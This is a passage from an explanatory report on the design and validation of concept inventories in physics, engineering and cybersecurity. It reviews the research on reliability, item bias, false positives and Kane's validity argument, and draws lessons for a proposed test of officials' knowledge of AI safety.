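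Most of the research finds a general ability of this kind. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) calls the finding that a single factor explains most of the variation "fairly robust". This supports reporting a total score, as Hestenes and Halloun advised, and counts against reporting sub-scores. Sub-scores based on only a few items are also unreliable. Five items with an average correlation of 0.15 have an alpha of only 0.47. PhysPort's scoring tool nevertheless lets teachers break down their results by cluster.

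Another physics test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, shows that useful sub-scores are possible. According to *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2020), its items form five groups that match the physics, with alphas from 0.66 to 0.93. An earlier analysis found three, probably because it included only 146 students. Developers who want a separate score for, say, understanding how training shapes an AI system's behaviour would have to plan several items that depend on this idea and little else, each with its own scenario.

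### Items that are unfair to one group

Men have usually scored higher than women on the Force Concept Inventory, and most researchers have looked for causes in the students, such as preparation or confidence. Traxler and colleagues asked whether some of the difference came from the questions. They tested for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people from different groups who have equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly.

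The data came from four American universities and formed three samples, but only the largest, with 3,628 men and 1,088 women at the end of the course, was big enough for firm conclusions. The researchers sorted students by total score. At each score they compared men's odds of answering an item correctly with women's, and they combined the results into one odds ratio for the item. A standard scale converts this ratio into

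Δ = −2.35 × ln(men's odds / women's odds).

Values of Δ between −1 and 1 are negligible, and values beyond 1.5 in either direction are large. If men have twice the odds of answering a question correctly as women with the same total score, Δ is −1.63, which is a large difference in men's favour.

Six items favoured men by a large margin and two favoured women. Item 23, about the path of a rocket after its engine shuts off, was the most extreme, with 77% of men and 45% of women answering correctly. Its Δ of −2.70 means that men had about three times the odds of answering correctly as women with the same total score. Two earlier studies had also found the item unfair to women.

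The researchers could not explain the pattern. On two of the rocket questions, the most popular wrong answer would be right if the engine gave only a brief push, and some readers may take the word "thrust" to mean this. Films and video games may have made rockets and falling objects more familiar to men. But the two items that favoured women are about a hockey puck and a broken-down truck, so familiarity does not obviously explain those.

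To see how much these items mattered, Traxler and colleagues removed the unfair ones in rounds, recalculating each time, until no remaining item showed more than a negligible difference. This took out ten items:

| Sample | Gap on 30 items | Gap on 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (4,716 students) | 8.0 points | 4.3 points |
| 2 (two universities) | 12.9 points | 11.4 points |
| 3 (443 students) | 13.5 points | 12.7 points |

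Eight of the ten items had favoured men, so removing all ten was likely to shrink the gap. More surprisingly, the ten items accounted for nearly half of the gap in the largest sample. In the other two samples, women did worse on most questions, and removing a few made little difference. Women in the largest sample had slightly higher course grades than men, so they were probably not weaker students. The cause of the remaining gap is unknown.

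The ordinary checks would have missed most of these items, since only two of the ten also consistently failed on difficulty or discrimination. Because most of the students were men, statistics for the whole group mainly described how the items worked for men. Traxler and colleagues recommend that teachers report scores on both the full and the reduced test, and that they never use the unfair items to give students credit. Later work may not all agree with them. PhysPort lists a 2021 paper by Eaton titled *Evidence of measurement invariance across gender for the Force Concept Inventory*.

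Unfair items can also distort other analyses. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) found that four of them, items 21, 22, 23 and 27, form a separate factor, and interpreted them as questions about a constant force that starts or stops. Traxler and colleagues had noticed the same grouping in an earlier study and wondered whether the unfairness had caused it. When other researchers split the inventory into two shorter tests, four of the five items most unfair to women ended up in the same half, so the halves may not be equivalent for women.

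A test of AI safety knowledge would need the same check for engineers and lawyers, and for native and non-native speakers of English. To a machine-learning engineer, a "policy" can be the rule a system uses to choose its actions, while to an official it is a course of action set out by a ministry. An item that didn't make the meaning clear could be unfair to either group.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

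Hestenes and colleagues knew from interviews that students sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, measured how often this happens. They gave the test to 1,145 students starting physics courses at four Japanese universities, and added questions that checked the reasoning behind items 5, 6, 7 and 16.

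Item 7, for example, asks which path a ball on a string follows after the string breaks. In earlier interviews, some students had chosen the correct path because they thought a force was pushing the ball that way. The extra questions therefore asked separately for the direction of the force and of the velocity just after the break. If a student got item 7 right but missed either extra question, the researchers counted the item 7 answer as a *false positive*.

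Among students who scored 15 out of 30, 57% had a false positive on item 6, 62% on item 7 and 55% on item 16. The rate was 11% on item 5, for which interviews had revealed no such faulty reasoning. On average, false positives on these four items contributed 1.85 of the 15 points. They made up roughly 12–16% of the total for scores from 10 to 19, and about 2% for full marks.

The method is strict, since one careless slip on an extra question turns a right answer into a false positive. But some students will have answered the extra questions correctly by luck. Yasuda's report on the wider project, which collected 2,226 responses from universities in Japan and the United States, also puts the error at 10% or more for students with middling scores. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues estimated that some students' true scores could be less than half their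 raw scores. That figure is much less certain, because they used item 5 to estimate the error on the 26 items they had not examined.

Item 16 shows how easily the usual statistics miss this problem. It asks about a car pushing a truck at a steady speed, and confused students can get it right by accident. The same confusion does not help them on item 15, where the car is speeding up. In the American sample, 94% of men got item 16 right but only 60% got item 15 right. Yet in the two-parameter model, item 16 had the higher discrimination, 1.51 against 0.72. Someone choosing between them on that figure alone would keep the question that students can get right for the wrong reason.

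False positives matter less for comparing courses if they add the same amount to scores before and after teaching. Yasuda and colleagues doubt that the amount is the same, because the error varies with the score, but they do not yet know how much this distorts normalised gain.

### What the statistics cannot detect

The developer of a true–false test cannot tell from alpha, discrimination or the fit of a two-parameter model whether the answer key is correct or completely reversed. If the whole key is reversed, the strongest people get the lowest scores, but every correlation between items stays the same, so alpha does not change. Discrimination does not change either, because the old bottom group becomes the new top group and every item's *P* becomes 1 − *P*. The two-parameter model fits exactly as well as before, with the signs of θ and *b* reversed.

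Statistics can reveal a single mistake in the answer key because strong test-takers will do badly on that item, unless they share the mistake with the people who wrote the key. Such a shared mistake is unlikely in mechanics, but in AI safety, the experts who write the items and the highest scorers may have learned the same errors from the same papers.

Irrelevant questions can also pass these checks. Thirty questions about the founders and products of AI companies would probably have a high alpha, since people who follow the news would get most of them right. But their scores would be a poor measure of whether they understood why the park robot tips over its bins.

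The fairness check has a similar limit because it treats people with the same total score as equally able. If unnecessarily difficult English made every item harder for non-native speakers, their totals would fall too. The check would then compare them with native speakers who knew less about the subject, and it might find no unfair items.

No analysis of the answers can reveal a misconception that the answer choices leave out. *The effect of distracters on student performance on the force concept inventory* (Rebello and Zollman, 2004) compared four of the inventory's questions with open-ended versions. About the same percentage of students answered correctly in both formats, but many written answers matched none of the choices on the test.

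## What a score can be taken to show, with evidence from engineering

An official gets 20 of 25 items right on a test of AI safety knowledge, and her ministry puts her in charge of reviewing a new system. The ministry assumes that her score reflects what she knows, that she would do about as well on other questions about the subject, and that people who do well on such questions are good at reviewing real systems. Any of these assumptions could be false even if the test has a high alpha and every item passes its statistical checks.

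This is why the *Standards* define validity for a particular interpretation and use of scores, not for a test. Scores on the same 25 items could be valid for comparing two training courses but not for choosing a reviewer.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that this definition mixes two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. On his view, the official's score could accurately measure her understanding even if the ministry was wrong to rely on it. The dispute matters more to theorists than to test developers, who need evidence on both points whichever definition they accept.

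### Kane's chain

Michael Kane, an American specialist in testing, turned the modern view into a procedure. Developers first write down every inference that leads from a person's answers to the intended use, together with the assumptions behind it. Then they check whether the evidence supports each one. His chain usually has four links:

| Inference | What the ministry assumes | Evidence it needs |
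|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | Her 20 points come from understanding, not from flaws in the items or the key | Expert agreement on the key; cognitive interviews, in which people reason aloud as they answer |
| Generalisation: from the score to wider knowledge | She would get about 80% on another set of questions about the same ideas | A plan of how the items sample the subject; enough items; reliability |
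| Extrapolation: from knowledge to performance outside the test | She would notice if a company's safety tests measured the wrong thing | Correlations with performance on real tasks; comparisons of experts with novices |
| Decision: from expected performance to action | She should do the review | A defensible pass mark; evidence that choosing people this way has good results |

Generalisation and extrapolation are easy to confuse. In *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), generalisation extends an exam result to the tasks that the exam might reasonably have included, given its syllabus, while extrapolation extends it to the wider field in which people hope to use it. Reliability is evidence only for generalisation.

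Generalisation also requires a description of the subject. Lamkin, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visualization Instructors Want Students to Learn?*, built one from the syllabuses of 38 university data visualisation courses, then interviewed ten instructors about it. Test developers in AI safety could do something similar, but a description based on university courses might leave out much of what a regulator needs.

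Extrapolation from test scores to performance outside the test is often the weakest step in the argument. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) cites research at a British university in which scores on an English test predicted some results for postgraduates but little or nothing for some groups of undergraduates. Scores can also become less predictive over time if the work changes but the test stays the same.

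The correlation weakens at each step from scores to knowledge to the quality of people's reviews. If scores correlate at 0.9 with knowledge, knowledge correlates at 0.5 with review quality, and scores are related to review quality only through knowledge, then scores correlate with review quality at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. They would account for about 20% of the variation in how well people review systems. That might be enough to justify offering someone a course, but hardly enough to justify firing them.

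### How Steif built the statics inventory

Engineering educators have tested more of this chain than most other educators have. Statics is the study of forces on things that stay still, such as the beams of a bridge, and nearly all mechanical and civil engineers take a course in it. Its best-known inventory is now called the Concept Assessment Tool for Statics (CATS). It is unrelated to the Cybersecurity Assessment Tools, the project Sherman and colleagues worked on, which has the same initials.

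Paul Steif, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, started from a study of students' typical errors, most of which occurred when they drew the forces acting on one part of a structure. He sorted the ideas they lacked into four groups, including the principle that forces between bodies come in equal and opposite pairs. In *A Statics Concept Inventory*, Steif and Dantzler (2005) report that one developer wrote most of the questions and that a few colleagues at other institutions criticised successive versions. The four distractors for each question came from students' written answers to open-ended questions, according to *The Development of a Spanish Version of the Statics Concept Inventory (CATS)* (González García, Nieves and colleagues, 2012).

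In one question, a tipping truck's load bed rests on a roller, and students must find the direction of the roller's force on the bed. A freely turning roller can push only at right angles to the surface. The question also includes an irrelevant coefficient of friction, and one wrong choice tilts the force by the angle a student would get by using the coefficient. Like most of the 27 questions, this one needs almost no arithmetic, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a misconception than an arithmetic mistake.

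In the spring of 2004, 245 students at five universities took the test, and alpha was 0.89. Steif then replaced eight of the questions and improved many others, partly so that at least one student would pick each wrong choice.

### What the statics scores predicted

*Psychometric Analysis of a Statics Concept Inventory* (Steif, 2005) tested the extrapolation link by comparing the inventory scores of mechanical engineering students at Carnegie Mellon with their results in four course exams. The average inventory score rose from 41% before the course to 76% near its end. The later score correlated at 0.64 with the exam average, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation in exam averages. This is good evidence that the inventory measures something students need for solving statics problems. But the exams tested the same ideas in the same course, so the correlation is not evidence of how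 well students would design safe bridges.

Scores from before the course correlated with exam scores at 0.54, but at only 0.31 among students who had started below 14 out of 27. Steif concluded that instructors should not use the inventory to screen out students at the start, or even treat a low score as a reason for concern. Part of this drop is expected, because removing the high scorers leaves less variation to correlate. If the scores were roughly normally distributed and the relationship equally strong throughout, this alone would have reduced the correlation to about 0.4. But his advice doesn't depend on the drop, because many students with low initial scores did well and he had designed the test to measure progress rather than readiness.

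He also asked whether the sub-scores, each based on three to five questions, reflected particular weaknesses. One exam problem required students to draw the force from a roller, and another required them to work out the friction between sliding blocks:

| Exam problem | Inventory sub-score | Students who did badly on the problem | Students who did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roller | Roller | 65% | 87% |
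| Roller | Friction | 65% | 76% |
| Friction | Roller | 72% | 80% |
| Friction | Friction | 61% | 83% |

For each problem, only the matching sub-score in this table differed by more than chance would easily explain, which suggests that the sub-scores carry some specific information. But in the full results, students who got the roller force wrong were also 23 points behind on questions about replacing one set of forces with an equivalent set, a slightly larger gap than on the roller questions. A low roller sub-score may therefore reflect a general weakness in statics.

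The decision link had the least support. Steif emailed students their results for each concept and offered an evening session on the questions, to see whether the feedback would help them. Only six students came, and their scores on the next exam showed no clear pattern. Even a test that correctly identifies what people misunderstand may not lead to better teaching.

### Redesigning the thermal and transport inventory

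The Thermal and Transport Concept Inventory covers heat transfer, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. In *Preliminary Results from the Development of a Concept Inventory*, Olds, Streveler and colleagues (2004) described how they wrote and first tried out the questions. In *Concept Inventories Meet Cognitive Psychology*, Miller, Streveler and colleagues then analysed results from four American engineering schools to identify students' misconceptions.

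Members of the team later set out the claims they wanted the scores to support, and realised that a better instrument would support them more strongly. *Continuous Improvement of a Concept Inventory* (Gane, Denick and colleagues, 2015) describes how they rebuilt it. They used *evidence-centred design*, in which developers decide before writing any items what people should understand, what behaviour would be evidence of it and what tasks would bring out that behaviour. The team also kept a table linking every answer choice to a concept or misconception, much as Hestenes and colleagues had done for force.

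The developers ran three sets of cognitive interviews, each on five or six items, and revised both the questions and their description of the subject. The second version of the description added concepts and misconceptions, and the third cut them back to a few central ideas. Eleven years after the 2004 paper, they had not yet collected large-scale data on the final version.

### Three claims about a score

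Developers of concept inventories tend to claim that the total score measures overall understanding, that sub-scores measure understanding of particular concepts, and that wrong answers reveal misconceptions. In *Developing and Validating a Concept Inventory* (2015), Jorion, Gane and colleagues matched each of these claims to the evidence that would support it.

For the total score, they check alpha, the error on individual scores, each item's difficulty and discrimination, and the fit of an item response model. For sub-scores, they first remove faulty items, then check the alpha of each group of items and use factor analysis to see whether students' answers fall into the developer's groups. They recommend at least three items per concept.

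To identify misconceptions, they compare the distractors that strong and weak students choose. Another option is a model that assigns a level of ability to every answer choice, so that some wrong answers show more understanding than others. They also hold that a trainer can attribute a misconception to a person only if it recurs across several items. This standard is hard to meet, since hardly any of Halloun and Hestenes's physics students held to a mistaken belief across all the similar questions.

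Jorion and colleagues applied these checks to the statics inventory and to the Dynamics Concept Inventory, a 29-item test about moving bodies, with five items taken from the Force Concept Inventory. Both inventories' developers had made all three claims.

| Claim | Dynamics (966 students) | Statics (1,372 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The total measures overall understanding | Modest support: alpha 0.74, but several items were too easy, too hard or poor at separating students | Strong support: alpha 0.89, with only one item outside the usual limits |
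| Sub-scores measure particular concepts | Not supported: most sub-scores were unreliable | Supported for low-stakes use: seven of nine sub-scores were reliable enough |
| Wrong answers reveal misconceptions | Not supported | Not supported |

Alpha can be used to estimate how far a student's total may be from their true score. The error on an estimate of the true score is roughly the standard deviation multiplied by √(α(1 − α)). For dynamics, this is 4.6 × √(0.74 × 0.26), or 2.0 points, so a student who scored 14 has about a 68% chance of a true score between 12 and 16. Jorion and colleagues also give 2.0 for statics, but this is probably a mistake, since their standard deviation and alpha for statics yield 1.7.

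The dynamics sub-scores failed partly because the developers had divided 29 items among 14 concepts, leaving some concepts with only one item. Jorion and colleagues removed four items that correlated negatively with others, and then found that eight of the remaining 25 did not belong to any factor. They concluded that removing bad items would not be enough and that the test needed more good ones.

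The statics inventory had about three items for each of nine concepts, and its eight factors matched these concepts closely. A model that included a general understanding of statics fitted better than one that treated the concepts as unrelated. Even so, Jorion and colleagues were lenient about reliability. Most sub-scores had alphas between 0.33 and 0.72, which is respectable for three items but too low for judging an individual student.

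The failure of the third claim matters most to anyone copying the method, because the main reason to build a concept inventory instead of an ordinary test is to learn from wrong answers. On the dynamics inventory, too few students chose some distractors to allow analysis, and some students seemed to struggle with the wording. On the statics inventory, several distractors in the same item represented the same misconception. If choices A, B and D of the park item all counted as signs that a person thinks machines have wishes, anyone who guessed wrongly would appear to hold that belief.

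Steif and Dantzler had nevertheless concluded that their results revealed how common certain misconceptions were. The results show how often students chose each wrong answer, but showing why would require interviews or extra questions about students' reasoning, like the questions Yasuda and colleagues added to the Force Concept Inventory. Jorion and colleagues had neither, so they showed that evidence for the misconceptions was missing but did not rule the misconceptions out.

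### Weak support for an electronics inventory

A test can follow the usual format and still lack support for even its total score. Mario Simoni and colleagues introduced the Electronics Concept Inventory in 2004. It has 35 questions, each with three distractors based on what the developers saw as common misconceptions. The developers asked outside professors to each write one new question and name one to remove. In *What Does it Test?* (2026), Shayegani, Yoon and Bucks found no earlier data on the inventory's validity or reliability, although it was more than 20 years old.

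The study analysed the answers of 210 final-year students at one American university. Alpha was 0.65 for all 35 items, below the usual minimum of 0.7 for research. Factor analysis reduced the test to 19 items in three groups, and alpha for these was 0.61.

Shorter tests usually have lower alphas, so the lower figure does not mean that the retained items were the wrong ones. An alpha of 0.65 on 35 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of 0.05, and 19 items with the same average would have an alpha of about 0.50. The retained items are therefore somewhat more consistent than the full set, but still too inconsistent for a dependable score.

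The groups were also hard to interpret. One consisted of just two questions, about semiconductors and small electrical signals. The similarity Shayegani and colleagues saw was that neither had a diagram. Five questions tested basic circuits, which students should learn before electronics, but they didn't form a group of their own. Several others were about a type of transistor that many introductory courses may no longer teach.

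The data may explain some of the weakness. The students took the test long after their electronics courses, and those tested in 2015 got the questions in a different order. A sample of 210 is also small for a factor analysis of 35 items. Shayegani and colleagues expect a better question order to improve reliability, but they have not tested this. For now, an instructor has little basis for judging a student by the score, and even less for diagnosing one from any group of items.

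### The same test with new people and new uses

Evidence can also fail to carry over to a new group of test-takers when the test stays the same. At the University of Puerto Rico, González García and colleagues had four engineering professors translate the statics inventory into Spanish, and ten graduate students tried it and reported unclear questions. Early results from the next phase suggested that students there had misconceptions that none of the English distractors covered. If those results hold, even a perfect translation would miss some of what these students get wrong. Developers who wrote distractors from interviews with machine-learning engineers could similarly miss mistakes that legislators make.

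Using a concept inventory for a new purpose, such as a pre-test, can also cause problems. The Carnegie Mellon students averaged 41% before their statics course, about twice what guessing among five choices would give, but they had already spent about three weeks on statics in their first year. Papadopoulos, Santiago-Román and Perez Vargas (2016) report that scores from before a statics course typically match random guessing, and that the wrong answers are unlikely to reveal firm beliefs. They suspect that many questions use technical terms or symbols that beginners have not met. To replace the inventory as a pre-test, they wrote ten questions about familiar situations, with hardly any jargon.

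The American Mathematical Society's *Does the Calculus Concept Inventory Really Measure Conceptual Understanding of Calculus?* (2016) describes the same fault in another subject. Some questions on the Calculus Concept Inventory use the notation *f*′(*x*), which a student who has never studied calculus would not understand.

An AI safety test that mentioned "reward functions" or "fine-tuning" would have this problem with most officials. A ministry could still use it to compare courses, but trainers would learn almost nothing about what officials believed from their answers before the course, so they would not know which misconceptions to address.

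## The cybersecurity inventories and the search for lasting concepts

Cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI safety than mechanics or statics, because its technology changes quickly and the best answer to a problem often depends on who is attacking and what they can do. The Cybersecurity Assessment Tools project began in 2014, after a US National Science Foundation workshop made a concept inventory its top recommendation for cybersecurity education. Alan Sherman, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), started the project with Geoffrey Herman, an expert in engineering education. Sherman and colleagues were still validating the questions six years later, though they recall that they had not expected 25 multiple-choice questions to be hard to write.

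The team planned two tests of 25 items each. The Cybersecurity Concept Inventory is for students who have just finished a first course in the subject, and the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment is for those finishing a full undergraduate programme. *Initial Validation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, by Offenberger, Herman and colleagues, explains that the team designed the introductory test for computer scientists, the largest group of future professionals, although policymakers, doctors and managers also take cybersecurity courses. The paper says only that the test may provide useful insights about these other groups.

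### Asking experts what will last

The team wanted about five concepts that were important, difficult and "timeless". In autumn 2014 it ran two Delphi processes, one for each test, in which 36 experts rated topics anonymously over several rounds. Parekh, DeLatte and colleagues report in *Identifying Core Concepts of Cybersecurity* that all the experts had doctorates. Twenty-six taught at universities or colleges, five worked in industry and five in government.

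Each expert first listed ten topics. The organisers merged similar suggestions and kept every topic that at least two people had named. The experts then rated each topic from 1 to 10 for importance, difficulty and timelessness. A 10 for timelessness meant that the topic would matter across nearly all technologies for the foreseeable future, and a 1 meant that it would probably soon be irrelevant. In the next round, the experts saw the median rating and the range of the middle half, and anyone who still rated outside that range had to explain why in writing. Everyone read these anonymous explanations before rating a third time. The work took eight weeks, and 15 to 22 experts answered each round.

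The first lists for the two tests were unexpectedly similar. Many suggestions for the introductory test involved *adversarial thinking*, which means reasoning about opponents who are trying to defeat one's goals, including what they want and what they are able to do. The organisers restarted that process and asked only for topics of this kind. Of the 38 topics that resulted, five had a median importance of 9:

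| Concept | Median difficulty |
|---|---|
| Identify vulnerabilities and failures | 8 |
| Identify attacks on confidentiality, integrity, availability and authentication | 8 |
| Devise a defence | 7 |
| Identify the security goals | 6 |
| Identify potential targets and attackers | 5 |

Both tests were based on these five, although the experts had rated a separate list of 53 topics for the advanced test. Its top five included privacy and ethics. Ten of the 15 experts who answered a question about it agreed that ethics and communication skills belonged in a separate test. The organisers' choices shaped what the tests measured as much as the ratings did. A similar choice for an AI safety test could exclude most of what a policymaker needs to know.

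The timelessness ratings added little to the importance ratings. The two correlated at 0.67 for the introductory test and 0.86 for the advanced one, and experts gave a topic the same number for both more than half of the time. Parekh and colleagues left timelessness out of their main results and ranked the topics by importance. The most important topics may also be the most lasting, or the experts may have been unable to forecast and repeated their importance rating. Parekh and colleagues expected some ratings to change. The experts had dismissed homomorphic encryption, which allows computers to work on data without decrypting it, as esoteric and unimportant, but the researchers guessed that people would eventually see it as very important.

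The highest-rated topics were also the most abstract. "Identify vulnerabilities and failures," for example, covers at least seven narrower topics on the same list. Specialists in different areas can all accept such a broad label, and it is unlikely to go out of date, but it gives question writers little guidance.

### Four kinds of mistake

In spring 2016 the team interviewed 26 students from three institutions, all of whom had completed at least one cybersecurity course. Each student spent about an hour reasoning aloud about four scenarios. Sherman, Oliva and colleagues (2017), in *Creating a Cybersecurity Concept Inventory*, sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

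- Overgeneralisations, such as the belief that no communication over the internet is secure.
- Conflated concepts, such as confusing authentication (checking who someone is) with authorisation (deciding what they may do).
- Biases, such as assuming that physical security is usually stronger than software security, or that data is usually safer in the United States.
- Incorrect assumptions, especially about what an attacker cannot do.

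In one scenario, a shopping site records a database error when a user named Mike O'Brien registers. The apostrophe may have ended a piece of text too early. If so, an attacker could type commands into the same form, and the database might run them. One student thought checking the input on the user's own computer would be enough, because checking it on the server would cost too much. But attackers control their own computers and can skip the check. The team used this mistake as a distractor, and the correct answer is to clean up the input on the server.

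Many distractors could not come from the interviews, because the team wrote some of the scenarios afterward. It based these distractors on general misconceptions, such as the belief that encryption solves everything. Sherman and colleagues now "very strongly" recommend the simpler method of giving students the actual stem without choices and collecting their wrong answers.

### Rewriting the switchbox item

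One item on the advanced test describes a company with two networks. The main network has email and internet access. The accounting network has the accounting server and no internet connection. Some employees need both, so their computers have a switch that physically connects them to exactly one network at a time. Computer A uses only the main network, and Computer B has a switch. In paraphrase, the item changed like this:

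| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | What security goal is the design mainly meant to achieve? | Which action does the design best prevent? |
| A (correct) | Stop employees from getting at accounting data from home | Employees reaching the accounting server from home |
| B | Keep malware off the accounting network | Infecting the accounting network with malware |
| C | Stop employees from using wireless connections in accounting | Computer A communicating with Computer B |
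| D | Stop accounting data from being smuggled out | Emailing accounting data |
| E | Let only authorised users into the accounting network | Getting into the accounting network without authorisation |

A is correct because people at home would have to come in through the internet, and the switch never joins the two networks. The team originally wanted D, data theft, to be the correct answer, but then realised that the design does not prevent it. Someone at Computer B can save a file from the accounting server, flip the switch and email it, and malware can travel the other way.

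The first stem was poor because nobody can tell from a network diagram what its designer mainly intended. In an intermediate version, the team asked which goal the design "best supports", but this sounded like praise for a bad design. They also dropped the wireless choice because nothing in the scenario involved wireless connections.

In March 2020 the team tried the item on paid online workers, and more of them chose E than A in both versions. These workers were poor substitutes for cybersecurity graduates. Only ten of 425 valid responses, including those from workers who saw no choices, had the right answer to a simple sum in binary. Even so, their answers led the team to reconsider E and concede that it had some merit, since the design does keep out intruders from the internet. The team narrowed E to unauthorised access by someone using Computer B. Some workers also thought the switch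 might connect a computer to both networks at once, so the team added "exactly one" to the scenario.

### Why experts disagreed with the key

The team asked outside experts to take the tests, then showed them the answer key and asked them to rate each item. Some disagreed with a few answers, usually because they had assumed something the scenario didn't state. For example, an expert might assume that employees keep copies of accounting files on Computer B. Those copies could be accessible from home whenever the computer was on the main network, so the first version of A would be wrong. Sherman and colleagues found that experts had more trouble than students deciding what to assume, possibly because the experts knew of more factors that might matter.

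*The CATS Hackathon*, by Sherman, Oliva and colleagues (2019), describes a two-day meeting at which 17 specialists wrote and revised items. It identifies differences in how experts weighed competing considerations as a second cause of disagreement.

The team told test-takers not to make unstated assumptions and to choose the best available answer, even if it was not ideal. It also added details about the system and the attacker to the scenarios. The team had planned to use each scenario for several items, but the details that gave one item a single best answer often made the scenario unsuitable for another. Adding detail can settle what an expert should assume, but it does not always settle how much weight the expert should give each consideration.

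Most of the experts who objected changed their minds after the team explained its reasoning. This is weaker evidence for the answer key than independent agreement, because people may defer to those who wrote the test. Counting how many experts choose the official answer before they see it is a better check.

### Trials with students

Twelve experts reviewed the draft introductory test, and 142 students at six universities had taken it by December 2018. Alpha was 0.78, good enough for research, but the test was too hard. The average score was 8.6 out of 25, compared with 5 for guessing alone. On 21 of the items, fewer than half of the students chose the right answer.

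The hardest item was about two countries that do not trust each other and want a monitoring device to send messages that neither can alter. The device attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. Both countries have the key, so either could change a message and calculate a new code. The correct answer was that the design could not meet the requirements. Only 18% of the top third of students chose it, while 59% chose a flawed design that also included the time. If the team had marked that design as correct, the item's discrimination would have risen from 0.24 to 0.35.

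The answer key was nevertheless correct. Offenberger and colleagues blamed the wording of the correct choice, which worked like "none of the above" and gave students no claim to check. They rewrote it to say that either country could modify the message. In the next study, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 32%. The statistics had shown a problem with the item, but ruling out an error in the key required knowledge of cryptography.

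The pilot did not support scoring the five concepts separately. Each concept had five items, and the alphas of these groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.50, averaging 0.40. If all the items on a 25-item test with an alpha of 0.78 were equally related, any five of them would have an alpha of about 0.41. On average, then, the items for one concept were no more closely related than items picked at random. Clerical errors may be partly responsible, since the paper's text puts the item about the two countries under vulnerabilities but a table puts it under targets and attackers. Offenberger and colleagues think the concepts overlap too much to separate. They also point out that the experts had no concerns about the items' content, but an expert can approve an item without checking that it depends on only one concept.

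The main study ran from September 2019 to May 2020. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 574 students started the revised test. After removing those who did not finish or took less than 15 minutes, the researchers analysed results from 354 students at 29 colleges. Alpha was again 0.78, and removing any single item would not have raised it.

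The two-parameter model fitted the answers better than the Rasch model. Item difficulties ranged from −2.00 to 2.04 and discriminations from 0.37 to 1.47. The test was most precise for students just above average ability. It could estimate a student's ability to within half a standard deviation, with 68% confidence, for students between 0.61 standard deviations below average and 1.17 above.

The item results imply an average score of about 11 out of 25. Poulsen and colleagues credit their revisions for the better results, but they tested different students, and removing rushed attempts would also have raised the average. The study supports using total scores to compare groups of computer science students after a first course. The researchers had no demographic data to check whether items were unfair to some groups, had not given the test to students before a course, and had no comparable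 test to check the scores against. It is also unknown whether high scorers are better at protecting real systems.

The evidence for the advanced test is more limited. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Curriculum Assessment* (Herman, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 193 students from seven colleges and found that the test was reliable but difficult, and most informative about strong students. According to UMBC's *Prof. Sherman & colleagues win SIGSCE best paper award*, it gives more information about above-average students than other inventories do.

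### Recruitment and cost

The team had hoped to test 1,000 students on each inventory. It emailed instructors it did not know, and about 1% responded. People at conferences often promised to help and then did nothing. Directly contacting instructors the team already knew worked best, but many introductory courses run only once a year, and students are not ready for the test until near the end. Almost no students took the test outside class unless the instructor offered an incentive such as extra credit.

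The colleges in the main study supplied about 12 usable results each. At that rate, 1,000 results would have required more than 80 colleges. If the team had recruited only by cold email and every reply had led to a class taking part, it would have had to email more than 8,000 instructors.

Sherman and colleagues divided their total funding by the 50 items on the two tests and got $21,756 per item, which implies a total of nearly $1.1 million. The per-item figure overstates what the items cost, since the money also paid for other research. The main results for the introductory test appeared seven years after the project began, and those for the advanced test after nine.

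Another team started with many more items and used statistics to choose among them. *Validation of a Secure Programming Concept Inventory* (2023) describes how the developers tried 225 items with 690 students at four institutions and kept 35. With this method, developers can be less certain about each item at the start, but they depend even more on finding test-takers.

### How far the concepts lasted

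The five concepts are general enough to apply to a bank vault, and the team first wrote some items about buildings, transport and ordinary mail. It dropped those items because cybersecurity takes place in computer systems. Every item therefore had to involve some technology, which can go out of date even if the concept does not.

Poulsen and colleagues list the topics of the 25 items in the introductory test. Eight items are about particular techniques, such as two-factor authentication, biometrics and public-key cryptography, and four more are about network design. Some of these topics will probably last, since public-key cryptography has already been in use for decades. The item with the highest discrimination is about how a law firm can stop a rival from reading client records on its local network. The best answer is to disconnect the network from the internet, though many students preferred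 a state-of-the-art firewall. The item requires little technical knowledge, but it would seem odd to students who had only known firms that keep their records in the cloud.

The advanced test depends more on technology, because many of its items include a program, a log file or a network diagram. In *Instructions for Taking the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory (CCA)*, Sherman, Golaszewski and colleagues tell students that the test is not meant to be about "specific technical knowledge". At the two-day meeting, the specialists tried to avoid requiring such knowledge by describing what a technology does instead of naming it. For example, they would write that a protocol encrypts a file with a key the two sides have agreed on. This helps people who do not know the name, but it does not keep an item current if the technology falls out of use.

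One item from that meeting shows a log in which three employees seem to pass company data to one another using a USB drive, a file-sharing site and a smartphone. Students have to notice that the amounts of data nearly match. The reasoning will stay correct, but the item may become harder for people who have never seen such a log, even if they can think like an attacker. Sherman and colleagues admit that timeless items were difficult to write, especially for the advanced test.

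Choosing lasting concepts limited the scope of the tests, and it is hard to imagine any of the five becoming irrelevant. However, the tests do not give separate scores for the concepts, and some items still involve current technology. It is unknown how well the items have aged, because there appears to be no published revision or re-validation of either test since the main studies. There also appears to be no published study that uses the tests to compare teaching methods, which was their purpose.

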